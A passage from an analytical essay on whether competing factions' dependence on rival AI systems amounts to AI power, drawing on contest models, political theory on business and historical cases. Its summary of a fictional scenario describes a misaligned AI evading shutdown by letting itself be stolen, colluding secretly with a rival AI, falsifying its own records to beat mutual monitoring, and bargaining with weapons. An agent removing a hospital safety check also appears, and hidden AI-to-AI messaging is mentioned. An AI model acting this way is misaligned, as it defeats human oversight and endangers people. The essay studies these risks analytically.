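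Scharre accepts much of the argument from rivalry and mostly disputes whether the competition should be called an arms race. He calls it a security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make others less safe, though he also warns of an "arms race in speed". As in Hendrycks's hypothetical war, rival armies would automate decisions to keep up with each other, even if the machines decided badly, and neither would gain a lasting advantage. Scharre also expects competition to cut testing short, as schedule pressure did during development of the V-22 Osprey aircraft. The program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

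Scharre gives one reason to expect less automation than the contest model implies, which is that officers want to control their own forces. He told 80,000 Hours that senior American officers generally want people to stay in the loop, and that Chinese officers he has spoken to were similarly skeptical of AI. Unlike the factions in the model, a faction that values control for its own sake will give up some advantage to keep people involved.

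Arbel and Tokson (2026), two law professors, fear that the race metaphor will weaken that resistance. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, they argue that military AI competition has no finish line, and that each country's investment convinces the other that the race is real. Leaders then feel pressure to delegate more to AI agents than they can properly oversee. Arbel and Tokson also stress that AI techniques spread quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI released its first. This rapid spread supports the assumption that both factions can buy about equally good AI, though it also means that a faction gains little from racing ahead.

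### Mutual limits

If AI cost 1.25 and both factions went back to relying on people at the same time, each would still net 25, and neither would depend on AI any longer. But each would be tempted to cheat, as with an agreement to refuse a lone seller.

| This faction nets | Rival uses people | Rival uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| If it uses people | 25 | 4 |
| If it uses AI | 64 | 25 |

When AI help is priced at 4, a faction that cheats on an agreement to use only people raises its payoff from 25 to 30.9. When competition between AI systems lowers the price, cheating raises the payoff from 25 to 64. The gain from cheating grows from about 6 to 39, so competition makes a ban harder to keep as well as more useful.

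The threat of retaliation, which usually sustains an agreement, also fails to deter cheating here. If one faction cheats and the other responds by using AI too, the cheater falls back to 25, the same as under the ban, so it gains for one round and loses nothing afterwards. A ban on AI therefore needs support from outside the contest, such as both sides' fear of losing control of misaligned systems or a shared wish to keep their people in practice.

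The factions can do better by limiting how hard they fight. Suppose each agrees to use only people and at most 1 unit of effort. Each still wins half the time but spends only 5, so it nets 45. A faction that secretly switched to AI and chose its best level of effort would net 79, a gain of 34. But once the agreement collapsed, both would net 25 again, so the cheater would get 20 less in every later round than under the agreement. If the factions expect to face each other for at least a few more rounds and can detect cheating quickly, each does better by keeping the agreement.

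Limits on AI systems would be hard to verify because, as Scharre observes, the systems are much harder to count than ships or ballistic missiles. States also have no regulator above them that could pause a war the way stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices move too fast. Scharre therefore recommends more modest steps, including sharing information about how each side tests its systems, joint declarations and codes of conduct. He also cites Charles Glaser's argument that a state is sometimes better off arming, even though its rival will respond, and sometimes better off holding back or negotiating.

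### What the model leaves out

In practice, people become a weaker fallback the longer they are idle, but the example keeps their cost fixed at 5 a unit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives two theoretical arguments for how this weakening could happen. In the "Missing Junior Loop", AI takes over the routine work that beginners used to learn from, so fewer people become experts. In the "Codifier's Curse", experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

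Suppose that years of disuse double the cost of human effort from 5 to 10. At an AI price of 4, the loss from giving up AI alone rises from 5.2 to 16.8. At a price of 1.25 it rises only from 21 to 23.8, because giving up AI alone would already have taken most of that faction's payoff. The larger change is in what AI systems could charge if competition ended, so a period of cheap AI can lead to higher prices later. A lone seller to both sides could now charge up to 10 a unit instead of 5, and the rent from an exclusive sale would rise from 66.7 to 81.8.

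If both fallbacks decay equally, a joint return to people still leaves the factions' payoffs from the contest unchanged, although they may miss the other work their staff once did. If only one decays, the agreement breaks down. With human costs of 10 for the weakened faction and 5 for its rival, the weakened faction would net 11 without AI and 25 with AI on both sides, so it has no reason to accept a ban.

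War can weaken the fallback directly. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that long wars in fragile states wear down institutions and encourage them to use AI for intelligence, coordination and decisions that people used to handle. They consider this plausible but dependent on circumstances, and think the effect could reverse if AI supports human officials instead of replacing them.

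Factions can also be unequal from the start. Suppose the same human costs of 5 and 10 reflect a permanent difference in skill. Without AI, the stronger faction nets 44 and the weaker 11. If both can buy equally good AI at 1.25, each nets 25, so the stronger faction would welcome a ban that the weaker would refuse. Unequal stakes have much the same effect. In the formulas of Díaz-García and colleagues, a contestant's chances depend only on the ratio of cost to value, so valuing the prize twice as much changes a faction's chances as much as halving its cost of effort.

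If AI instead widens the gap between factions, for example because one has far more computing power, both will spend less on the contest. In the simple Tullock contest, each side's spending equals the prize multiplied by its own chance of winning and by its rival's. That is 25% of the prize when the chances are even and 16% when they are 80 to 20. The pressure to use more AI is therefore greatest when rivals are evenly matched, which is also when a lone kingmaker has the most leverage.

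A third faction makes it harder to stay out of AI. Díaz-García and colleagues show that when three contestants value the prize equally, one will not compete if its unit cost is at least the sum of the other two's. If two factions buy AI at 1.25 and the third uses people at 5, the third drops out and gets nothing, whereas it would have kept 4 in the two-sided contest.

Extra effort may also bring diminishing returns. Tullock's general formula, given in *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022), raises each side's effort to some power before comparing them. If the power is one half, a side that puts in four times as much effort as its rival has odds of only two to one. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) gives a formula in which effort is proportional to this power, so halving the power halves what evenly matched sides spend. In the example with two rival AI systems,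 AI effort drops from 40 to 20 and total rent from 10 to 5. A faction that gives up AI while its rival keeps it loses 15 instead of 21. At an AI price of 4 it would lose only 2.7, so cheaper AI still makes the factions much more dependent. The same paper shows that steeply rising costs have the same effect as diminishing returns, so a shortage of chips or electricity could also restrain the race.

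The factions might also settle. They spend half the prize on fighting, so if they divided the prize equally instead, each could have 50. But each faction's share would depend on its disagreement point, which here is its payoff from fighting. A faction that had given up AI would net 4 in a fight and its rival 64. If they split the remaining 32 equally, the faction without AI would get 20 and the other 80. It would then lose 30 by giving up AI, more than the 21 it would lose in a contest. A settlement can save the factions nearly all their effort, but each still needs AI ready in case the settlement fails.

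### Technology that favors defense

Effort in the Tullock contest works equally well for both sides, whereas in cybersecurity, for example, one side attacks and the other defends. If AI helps the defender more, the attacker may decide that AI isn't worth buying, and the race could stop. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adapts the Tullock contest to study when this happens. The chance of a successful break-in is

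q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + m))

Here q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, h is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack, and m is the protection that the defender's AI adds.

Suppose break-ins succeed 20 percent of the time without AI. The attacker adopts AI that makes attacks four times as strong, and the chance rises to 50 percent. The defender then buys AI that adds nine times its original protection, which cuts the chance to 9 percent. But the attacker's AI also learns to evade the added protection, reducing it to three times the original and bringing the chance back to 20 percent. Both sides have paid for AI and the defender is as safe as before, but if the defender gave up its AI now, the chance of a break-in would rise to 50 percent.

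The discount in Bono's title is the loss of protection in the last step. An attacker gains more from evading widely deployed defenses, so the defender's own spending can make AI more valuable to the attacker. Bono measures the balance with a ratio, R, which is how much one more unit of attacking AI raises the danger divided by how much one more unit of defending AI lowers it. An R below 1 favors defense, but R rises as the defender invests more, so the defender can lose an early advantage.

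Bono finds that if attackers can't easily erode defenses, they stop using AI once the defender has invested a moderate amount. If erosion is severe, both sides settle into permanently high spending. In the first case, only the defender keeps using AI, an exception to the prediction that rivalry makes both factions rely on it. The defender still can't safely give up AI, because the attacker would then have a reason to return.

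Large organizations have many entry points for attackers, which can undo a defensive advantage. Suppose R is 0.5 at a single entry point. If there are ten entry points, and the security team has fixed capacity and cannot connect what it sees at different ones, R rises to 5. If a warning at any entry point helps fully at all the others, R returns to 0.5.

Whether AI will favor defenders in practice is disputed. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that defenders could use AI to find and fix software flaws before release, and that AI-written software might contain fewer flaws. But a company may hesitate to run an unpredictable AI system on its own network, while a criminal can release one and accept the consequences.

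Strong defenses can also make defenders compete with each other. Bono argues, without a formal proof, that an attacker who can choose among many victims will go where the expected gain is highest. Each organization then buys AI protection partly to become a less attractive target than its neighbors. Each purchase sends attackers toward other organizations, which then have to buy more, so defenders may spend too much on their own protection and too little on sharing warnings that would help them all.

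## Whether AI systems can gain power as a group without acting together

In the contest models, the factions use more AI and come to depend on it even though no AI systems act together. Whether this gives AI systems power is a separate question, because having power normally means being able to get one's way. Political theorists have debated a similar question about business. Firms compete and seldom follow a common plan, yet governments of every party take care not to upset them.

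### How competing firms constrain governments

Charles Lindblom's *The Market as Prison* (1982) helps explain how businesses can have power as a group without acting together. A government can't order people to invest, hire workers or lower prices, so it has to make these things worth their while. In *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, Farrelly (2007) gives the example of a government doubling the minimum wage overnight. Unemployment would rise and capital would leave the country. No employer would need to intend this as a punishment, since each would only be responding to higher costs. Politicians foresee the damage and don't propose such reforms. Lindblom describes the market as a prison for policymaking, although it makes change harder, not impossible.

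Block (1987), in *Revising state theory*, works out the mechanism in more detail. Governments need a healthy economy because a slump cuts their tax revenue, and because voters turn against leaders who preside over unemployment and shortages. Private investors largely determine how well the economy does, so they can punish any government simply by investing less. Block traces what tends to happen when a left-of-center government attempts major reforms:

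1. The government wins an election after promising more jobs, better social services and more income for the poor.
2. Currency traders expect inflation and sell the country's currency.
3. Businesses raise prices to protect their profits, so inflation does rise. The trade balance worsens and investors move money abroad.
4. The government must either drop its program or impose controls on prices, imports and currency exchange.
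5. If it imposes controls, firms lose the freedom to set prices, buy foreign supplies and move their money to safety, so they stop investing.
6. Unemployment and shortages follow. The government loses its majority, or the army removes it.

Block bases this sequence on several twentieth-century governments, including Salvador Allende's in Chile. Some business owners may also conspire against the government, but Block thinks conspiracy is unnecessary because separate decisions about money are enough to bring it down.

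This kind of power is crude because investors respond to their own prospects for profit, not to the long-term interests of business as a whole. Block's example is Louis Bonaparte's coup in France, which raised business confidence because it promised order, even though it threatened business owners' political rights. Business can therefore stop a policy without being able to choose a better one. It often doesn't need to choose, because officials who depend on investment look for ways to encourage it.

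In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) tested this theory with a formal model and found it false in one sense. With the right taxes and transfers, a government can divide consumption between workers and owners in almost any way without stopping private investment. Suppose a machine costs 10 and brings in 12, a return of 20 percent. If the government taxes profits at 50 percent but lets the owner deduct the machine's full cost from taxable profits, the machine costs 5 after tax and brings in 6. The return is still 20 percent, so the tax does not discourage the owner from buying the machine.

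Przeworski and Wallerstein found that a government may still depend on capital while it is changing its policies. A policy that does no harm once in force can reduce investment while people wait for it. If the tax in the example starts next year, a machine bought today costs the full 10 but brings in only 6, so owners put off buying. A reforming government may have to survive a slump before its policy can work, and could lose office first.

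Members of a group can also use the effects of their separate decisions to bargain deliberately. In *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, a study of policymaking under President Obama, Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018) argue that large banks and corporations often owed their influence less to donations and lobbying than to their control over investment. Businesses sometimes withheld investment while demanding policy changes, which the researchers call a capital strike. Even when market forces cause most of a slump, as in 2008, businesses can promise to invest again in return for concessions. Once this has worked, the threat of withholding investment may be enough to win further concessions.

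Other critics think Lindblom relied too much on economic structure. Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business* traces this objection from the political scientist David Vogel to more recent writers, who hold that business influence also depends on who negotiates and on prevailing ideas about how an economy should work. For example, a finance minister who thinks investors are bluffing will concede less than one who believes them.

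### What would have to be true of AI

This theory applies to AI only if governments need AI about as much as they need investment. One reason they might is that, in the contest models, a faction that gave up AI alone would see its payoff fall from 25 to 4. Officials who depend on AI would then have their own reasons to support it, for example by approving data centers and power stations, without any AI system having to ask.

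AI systems would also have to supply less work when they disliked a policy. Investors can legally leave their money idle, but an AI system has no legal right to stop working, and its operators can retrain or replace it. An obedient system will work as hard under strict oversight as under none. Any withdrawal of work would therefore have to come from the company that owns the system or from a misaligned system.

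Finally, separate AI systems would have to dislike the same policies. Firms tend to do so because they all want profit. AI systems with different goals might still all want more computing power and less human supervision, since both are useful for almost any goal. Without such overlap, their efforts to influence governments would largely cancel out.

Even if none of this holds, a country that restricts AI may lose ground to one that doesn't. This resembles capital flight, except that the threat comes from a human rival rather than from the AI.

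Przeworski and Wallerstein's result suggests that a government could tax away much of what AI earns without slowing its spread, if the tax exempted spending on expansion. Such a tax would lower the rent that AI systems or their owners collect, but it would not reduce the share of work that AI does or the government's dependence on it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that works by reducing people's leverage, so it doesn't require AI systems to withhold anything. States have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Because people could refuse, governments had a reason to consider what they wanted. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more inclusive and responsive. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people influence institutions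 mainly because institutions can't function without them, and less through deliberate acts such as voting.

Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders and have families among the population. An automated security force would lack both of these restraints and might be better at predicting protests and stopping them early. An AI-run economy would similarly weaken people's position. In the United States, labor receives about 60 percent of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, so people shape most of what it produces by working and buying. If AI takes over the work, people lose their wages and therefore much of their influence as customers.

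Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army and pay less attention to everyone else. Norway, however, earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs people to work as soldiers, judges and civil servants, and AI might replace them.

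Competition keeps the process going. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that delegate more, and countries that rely on people for defense or economic planning fall behind countries that rely on AI. Expectations speed this up. When people expect AI to take over a skill, employers stop teaching it and students stop learning it, so fewer people have the skill even before AI is ready to take over.

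People might not notice the danger in time. They could grow richer through redistribution or owning shares while their influence shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while automation is incomplete, then collapse before automation is finished. A long period of rising pay would therefore not guarantee workers' future position. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

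The obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Complying with laws that require human oversight costs money, so firms have a reason to evade them. If only some countries pass such laws, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues see limits on AI's influence mostly as a way to gain time.

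In this account, the power that people lose may go to other people rather than to AI systems. A president with an automated army, for example, needs the consent of fewer people and may be the main beneficiary. If the argument is right, AI will do more of the work and make more of the decisions, but it is unclear whose purposes AI will serve. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the change with measures such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision.

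### Does the mechanism need collusion?

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that people were ever in control of society, and thinks that AI systems would have to collude to exploit them. He thinks AI systems in China and America are unlikely to do so. He points out that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to exploit anyone except criminals. He expects checks and balances to last in a world with many AI systems and many owners.

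In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi argues that AI systems can gain power as a group without colluding. An owner who gives an AI system a goal and lets it act freely will outcompete one who approves each step, so most owners will eventually stop approving the steps. Zvi also thinks that competition between AI systems makes the outcome worse, because then no system can hold back for people's sake. He compares this to how checks and balances among people don't protect monkeys, whose survival depends on people wanting to keep them alive.

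Cowen and Zvi disagree mainly about ownership. Cowen assumes people will own the AI systems and keep control of them, in which case the gains go to some people, however unequally. Zvi expects many owners to give their systems so much freedom that ownership means little. An owner who can't follow a system's decisions, and who would lose money by overruling them, may keep the income without much control. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs, though those entrepreneurs were people with ambitions of their own.

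Zvi accepts most of *Gradual Disempowerment* but gives less weight to taxes as a source of ordinary people's influence. He thinks their remaining influence rests on their ability to rebel or refuse to work. If he is right, keeping citizens as taxpayers would do little to preserve their influence once the army and the police were automated.

Mohseni's 2026 bargaining model, in which people's share shrinks as AI needs them less, leads to a conclusion similar to Kulveit and colleagues' without relying on a theory of the state. In a 2026 essay on Trojan horses, Grace challenges the other half of the mechanism, the assumption that competition rewards whoever delegates most. A firm or army that hands authority to an unreliable system may do worse than a cautious rival. This would slow the process while AI systems make serious mistakes, but it would protect people less as the systems improved.

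### A scenario with rival AI systems

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* combines a race between factions with a secret alliance between AI systems. In its scenario, three American companies are a month apart in 2027, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, is more than six months behind. The race has already made the companies less careful. One of them, NeuroMorph, releases an AI agent that removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. The leading company, OpenBrain, builds a system called Agent-4 that has its own goals and works against its developers.

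Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover this and shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's AI, also misaligned, evades the company's monitoring and makes a pact with the stolen copy. The two systems become so intertwined that neither can do without the other. With Agent-4's help, the Chinese system improves enough to be renamed Deep-2.

The American government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the AI of a third company, Elaris Labs, to test each other for misalignment. This resembles proposals to have AI systems check one another, and it only partly works. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is dangerous, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts enough doubt on Elara-3 that human experts can't be sure which to believe. The president orders Agent-4 shut down despite this uncertainty.

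Agent-4 then publishes its own code and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It warns them that the United States will soon dominate the world with AI, and offers them the technology to keep up. It tells them that they may switch it off whenever they like, but that countries that decline its help will fall behind those that accept.

The United States responds by threatening sanctions against any country that runs Agent-4. It also sets aside 15 percent of its AI computing power for countries that allow inspections of their data centers, and gives them access to Elara-3. Its closest allies get limited votes on the committee that oversees American AI. Many countries accept. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse because they don't want to depend on the United States. They first give Agent-4 minor tasks, but as tensions rise, many governments put it in charge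 of aiming drones and cruise missiles.

In December an Iranian drone swarm attacks an Elaris data center. Agent-4 and Deep-2 now control enough weapons to do enormous damage, though they had recently put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent. They offer Elara-3 a settlement in which Deep-2 receives half of space, Agent-4 receives a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps Earth and the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House, which agrees. Other governments learn only of a public arms control treaty. The three systems design a new AI to enforce both the treaty and the secret deal.

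Several things raise the AI systems' power in this story, and only some of them require cooperation between systems:

| What AI systems gain | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Early and wide use of American AI agents | Competition between companies |
| A place for Agent-4 in more than a dozen governments | Fear of the United States, which Agent-4 and Deep-2 inflame |
| A place for Elara-3 in many other governments | American efforts to keep countries away from Agent-4 |
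| The improvement of China's AI into Deep-2 | Secret cooperation |
| Rights to three quarters of space | Secret cooperation, backed by weapons that rival governments handed over |

The competition for governments fits the argument from rivalry well. The United States and China have their own AI, so they lose less by refusing Agent-4, and the American offer gives other countries an alternative. This limits Agent-4's leverage. But countries that turn down one AI system adopt another, so AI ends up working in far more governments than before. Elara-3 gains influence this way without deceiving anyone.

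Without the secret cooperation, AI systems would still have done much more of the world's government and military work, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably not have obtained three quarters of space. According to commentary published with the scenario, each would probably have ended up powerless compared with the United States. Cooperation alone would not have been enough either, because if no government had wanted Agent-4's help, it would have survived in a few hidden data centers with hardly any weapons to bargain with. Even the split between the two misaligned systems reflects human rivalry, since Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because of China's computing power and the Chinese government's trust.

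The size of their share also depends on what they threaten to destroy, just as the price in a sale of nuclear weapons reflects the harm that a refusal would bring. They would probably lose a war, but unlike them, Elara-3 cares about the people who would die in it. An opponent that cared less about those people might have conceded less.

The scenario is fiction, and its author chose the turning points. The author thinks it equally plausible that the deal collapses and a world war follows, and chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to work out. Agent-4 also causes much of the fear that drives governments toward it, by spreading propaganda and by helping criminals whom governments then need AI to fight. The scenario is therefore weak evidence that rivalry alone would push countries this far.

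### Whether uncoordinated systems count as a group

Adding up the power of every AI system could be a mistake. If half of them work for one army and half for its enemy, they no more form a single power than the two armies do. The researcher Matthew Barnett goes further and expects future conflicts to be fought between mixed groups of AI systems and people. He argues that a system which escaped from an American company and helped North Korea would be aligned with North Korea, not misaligned in some general sense. On this view, wars happen when the institutions that normally keep the peace fail, and "AI against humanity" is a poor description of them.

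Barnett may be right about the alliances, but an alliance can include people without giving them much say. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work on each side. Although the two sets of AI systems are enemies, people are junior partners in both alliances and remain so whichever side wins. The systems' effects can also cancel out on one question and add up on another. Imagine that ten AI systems advise two rival governments, five on each side, and that each can shift a decision by one point. On which government should win, the two groups push five points in opposite directions and cancel out. But if all ten happen to favor less human supervision, they reduce it by five points in each government without any contact with one another.

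AI systems with overlapping aims are the closest parallel to competing firms, which fight over customers but all push against higher taxes. Such systems can get a result that people don't want even without a plan, so it makes sense to say they have power as a group, though only over questions on which their preferences agree. Experiments with AI agents can test whether real systems share such preferences or simply make the same mistakes.

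Thane Ruthenis doubts that the systems would keep acting separately. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* uses the story of the tribe and the two colonizing nations to show how each further round of talks gives the powerful another chance to protect their interests, while the weak are absent and can't protect theirs. Ruthenis also cites oligarchs who hate each other but still exploit the same population. AI systems might have other ways to reach agreement, such as hiding messages in ordinary text or inspecting each other's code. They could also jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals, much like the AI that enforces the deal in the AI Futures scenario.

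One commenter on Ruthenis's post objected that colonial powers spent much of their time fighting each other, and that native peoples took sides. The Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, and their choice of allies probably mattered. Ruthenis asked how often colonized peoples had come out ahead by playing both sides. Another commenter pointed out that engineers can deny AI systems the opportunity to negotiate. A system that answers one request and then forgets it has little chance to build a relationship with another system. That protection weakens as companies make AI agents more useful by giving them long-term memory and letting them work together.

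People could also try to outbid the other AI systems. Only one system has to expose a plot, and people can back their promises with courts and contracts, which conspirators planning to overthrow the law would find hard to match. A system that cared little about having more than modest resources might accept a modest payment, but one with larger ambitions probably wouldn't. People might also be unable to tell an honest informer from a rival spreading lies, as happened when Elara-3 and Agent-4 tested each other.

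Ruthenis's argument suggests that widespread dependence on uncoordinated AI systems is dangerous because they may later coordinate, but it does not show that they have power without coordination. Young and colleagues describe something similar in business, where a slump that nobody planned gives companies bargaining power.

The hardest case for the argument from rivalry is one in which every AI system faithfully serves its own faction. None of them demands anything, so leverage and rent are zero, although each faction still depends on AI. But if dependence is to count as AI power, it should at least make a difference when people try to end it together. Suppose both factions decide to use less AI:

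| The AI systems | How they respond | What could stop the factions |
|---|---|---|
| Serve their factions faithfully | They help carry out the decision | Mutual distrust and lost human skills |
| Each prefer to keep their role, without coordinating | Each advises its own side against the change or carries it out badly | The same obstacles, and bad advice on both sides |
| Cooperate secretly | They agree on what to tell each side and may threaten both | The same obstacles, and joint threats |

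When AI systems are faithful to the factions that use them, the factions are trapped by competition with each other and by their own neglect of their fallback. AI does more of the world's work, but calling this a gain in AI's power stretches the meaning of "power". As Zvi stresses, people in such a world can change course only by acting together, and their failure to do so would have the same effect whether or not the AI systems wanted anything.

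Most people can still lose power when AI systems serve faithfully, because a system that obeys a government obeys whoever runs it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions exactly. Citizens of both countries might want to use less AI, but their leaders might refuse because, with an automated army and civil service, they no longer need those citizens' cooperation.

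## Historical cases in which both sides enlisted rival outsiders

Rulers at war have often hired foreign armies without meaning to hand over their countries. When both sides do so, the foreigners roughly correspond to the rival AI systems in the argument, and the local claimants to the factions. Three such contests ended very differently. In south India, a British trading company helped a ruler to the throne and later came to govern the state. In the Byzantine Empire, foreign allies of both sides took much of the empire's land. The Swiss soldiers who fought for opposing powers in Italy mostly took their wages and went home.

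The same questions apply to each case: what the outsiders could demand, whether having a rival reduced what they could demand, how much the local factions came to depend on the outsiders, whether the outsiders coordinated, and who held power afterwards.

### The Carnatic Wars

In the 1740s the Carnatic, on India's southeastern coast, was a province of the fading Mughal Empire. A governor called the nawab ruled it under the loose authority of the nizam, who ruled the Deccan to the north. The British and French East India Companies had trading settlements on the coast, and when their war against each other ended in 1748, both still had the troops they had raised for it. Ramanujam (1968) explains in *British Relations with Tanjore* that neither company would disband its forces because each distrusted the other. Lending soldiers to Indian princes might cover the cost of keeping them and bring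 in land and trading rights, and it let the companies keep fighting each other while their countries were at peace.

Local princes soon needed soldiers. After the nizam died in 1748, his son and grandson fought over the succession. In the Carnatic, Chanda Sahib, whose family had ruled there before, challenged the nawab, Anwar al-Din. The French joined Chanda Sahib because they thought they were losing ground to the British under the nawab's rule. In August 1749 Chanda Sahib's coalition defeated and killed Anwar al-Din at Ambur. Only about 400 of the coalition's 36,000 men were French, and *Nawabi Karnatak* (Wibulsilp 2019) attributes the victory mainly to bribery, treachery and the nawab's death. The battle is therefore weak evidence that foreign soldiers were already indispensable.

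Anwar al-Din's son, Muhammad Ali, claimed the title and asked the British for help. He offered them a valuable district, agreed to pay the full cost of the war, and threatened to come to terms with the French if the British refused. Wibulsilp describes this as close to blackmail. In the model by Jehiel and colleagues, buyers pay a high price because they fear each other. Here the sellers, the British and the French, feared each other too. British officials in Madras wrote in 1753 that withdrawing their support would ruin Muhammad Ali, hand his capital, Arcot, to the French and shut the Company out of business there. The British therefore could not easily threaten to leave, which limited what they could demand. But Muhammad Ali still had to promise to pay for the whole war, because he would have lost it without British help.

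By early 1751 Muhammad Ali was under siege in the fort of Trichinopoly, and two thirds of his army had deserted. He proposed a plan to capture Arcot, and in August the British officer Robert Clive and one of Muhammad Ali's generals carried it out. Clive then held Arcot with 200 men against about 15,000, and other rulers began to think that the British might be a match for the French. A prince of Mysore lent Muhammad Ali a huge sum and brought more than 15,000 soldiers in return for a promise of Trichinopoly. The raja of Tanjore, a small kingdom nearby, also sent troops. In mid-1752 the allies defeated and killed Chanda Sahib.

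The Indian allies got little for their help. Muhammad Ali had never meant to give up Trichinopoly and offered other land instead. The prince of Mysore hesitated to break with him for fear of losing his money, then joined the French in 1753 and went home unpaid in 1755. Ramanujam argues that Tanjore's help decided the war and that the British could not have won if Tanjore had backed the French, though Ramanujam's focus on Tanjore may encourage a generous view of its importance. Muhammad Ali still treated its raja as a tributary afterwards, and in 1799 the British annexed the kingdom and left the raja a pension. An ally that decides a contest loses its leverage when the contest ends, unless it has already collected its reward or keeps an army in the country, as the British did.

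The two companies coordinated once, but only to reduce their involvement. In 1754 the French government recalled its ambitious governor, Joseph-François Dupleix, and his successor agreed with the British that neither company would interfere in disputes between Indian princes, which left Mysore without an ally. The truce lasted about two years. In the war that followed, the British reduced the French in India to five small trading stations, and in 1763 both countries recognized Muhammad Ali as nawab.

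### How the nawab lost his troops and revenue

After the French defeat, the nawab had far less to threaten the British with. Ramanujam writes that he had to pay both for the defense of Madras in 1759, because his friends lived there, and for the siege of the French town of Pondicherry, because his enemies did.

The nawab also paid for several battalions of Indian soldiers under British officers. In 1766 the Company's directors in London wrote that this arrangement would "keep the Nabob the more firm in our interest". They told their officials in Madras not to let the soldiers know that the nawab was paying them. A British civilian was to hand each man his wages, and the uniforms were to look nothing like those of the nawab's other troops.

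In 1769 the Company made peace with Mysore against Muhammad Ali's wishes. In 1771 he asked for three of the seven battalions he was paying for, to defend one of his tributaries against Tanjore, and the governor of Madras refused. "Even my own troops are not suffered to march," he complained. The Company attacked Tanjore later that year but soon made peace. It conquered the kingdom for him in 1773, after he had promised to pay for the campaign, fund ten battalions instead of seven and reward Company officials privately. Within three years the Company's directors ordered it to return Tanjore to its raja.

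A faction can lose its fallback even while trying to keep it, as the nawab did with his private army. He had agreed to disband it when the joint force began, but he kept enlarging it, and Wibulsilp cites estimates of at least 20,000 men in 1767 and 1769. In the 1770s he hired European officers away from the Company, smuggled in weapons through other European ports and had others made at Trichinopoly. The Company's directors secretly ordered that his troops receive older and worse weapons than its own. His larger problem was money, because he was paying for two armies and could command only one.

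Much of the money came from loans. According to Menon's *The Carnatic Debts and the Agrarian Crisis of the Eighteenth Century*, the nawab borrowed from the Company's employees from about 1760 to pay the Company. The interest was 36 percent a year at first, then 25, then 20. In 1767 his creditors combined these debts into one loan of £880,000 at 10 percent, although he had probably received less than £100,000 of it in cash. As security, they obtained the revenue of 15 districts, worth £320,000 a year. A manager in one province reported that the creditors' agents were collecting all the revenue of certain districts while the nawab's soldiers had gone unpaid for seven or eight months.

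Menon sees these debts as a form of bondage, whose cost fell on the peasants who paid the taxes. Wibulsilp thinks they did little to weaken the nawab before the late 1770s, and were also a way of tying the British to him, since his creditors wanted him to stay in power. Some bonds were bribes that he gave without receiving a loan. When a new governor, George Pigot, restored Tanjore to its raja in 1776, most of the Madras council overthrew him, and one of the nawab's biggest creditors reportedly paid for the coup. The two accounts are compatible, since the debts gave the nawab powerful friends in Madras, but each new loan used up revenue that he would later need for soldiers.

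He also set the outsiders against one another. In the early 1770s he courted the French and the Dutch, and appealed to the British king's envoy against the Company. In 1781 he sought a treaty with the Company's government in Bengal to escape its government in Madras. This worked while the British were divided. In 1784 Parliament put the Company under a board answerable to the British cabinet, and officials in India had much less freedom to make private deals with him.

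By then he had already lost most of his independence:

- In 1777, with his troops unpaid and mutinous, he had to disband 9,000 infantry in return for a loan.
- In 1781, during another war with Mysore, he assigned the revenue of the whole Carnatic to the Company for five years and kept one sixth for himself.
- In 1784 the governor of Madras banned recruitment without his own permission, cut the nawab's cavalry to a single regiment of 500 and enrolled many of the discharged men in the Company's army.
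- In 1787 the nawab, who had his revenue back, agreed to pay about £840,000 a year for debts and defense and to negotiate with no other state without the Company's consent.

Muhammad Ali was still nawab when he died in 1795. In 1801 the British took over almost all of his family's territory by treaty. By all three measures of collective share (rent, share of the work and dependence), outsiders held far more power in the Carnatic than in 1749, although by the end the British had nearly all of it.

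### The Byzantine civil war

The Byzantine emperor Andronikos III died in 1341, leaving a nine-year-old heir, John V. Andronikos's friend and chief minister, John Kantakouzenos, fought a regency led by the boy's mother, Anna of Savoy, for control of the government. Neither side had enough soldiers, so both sought them from the empire's neighbors.

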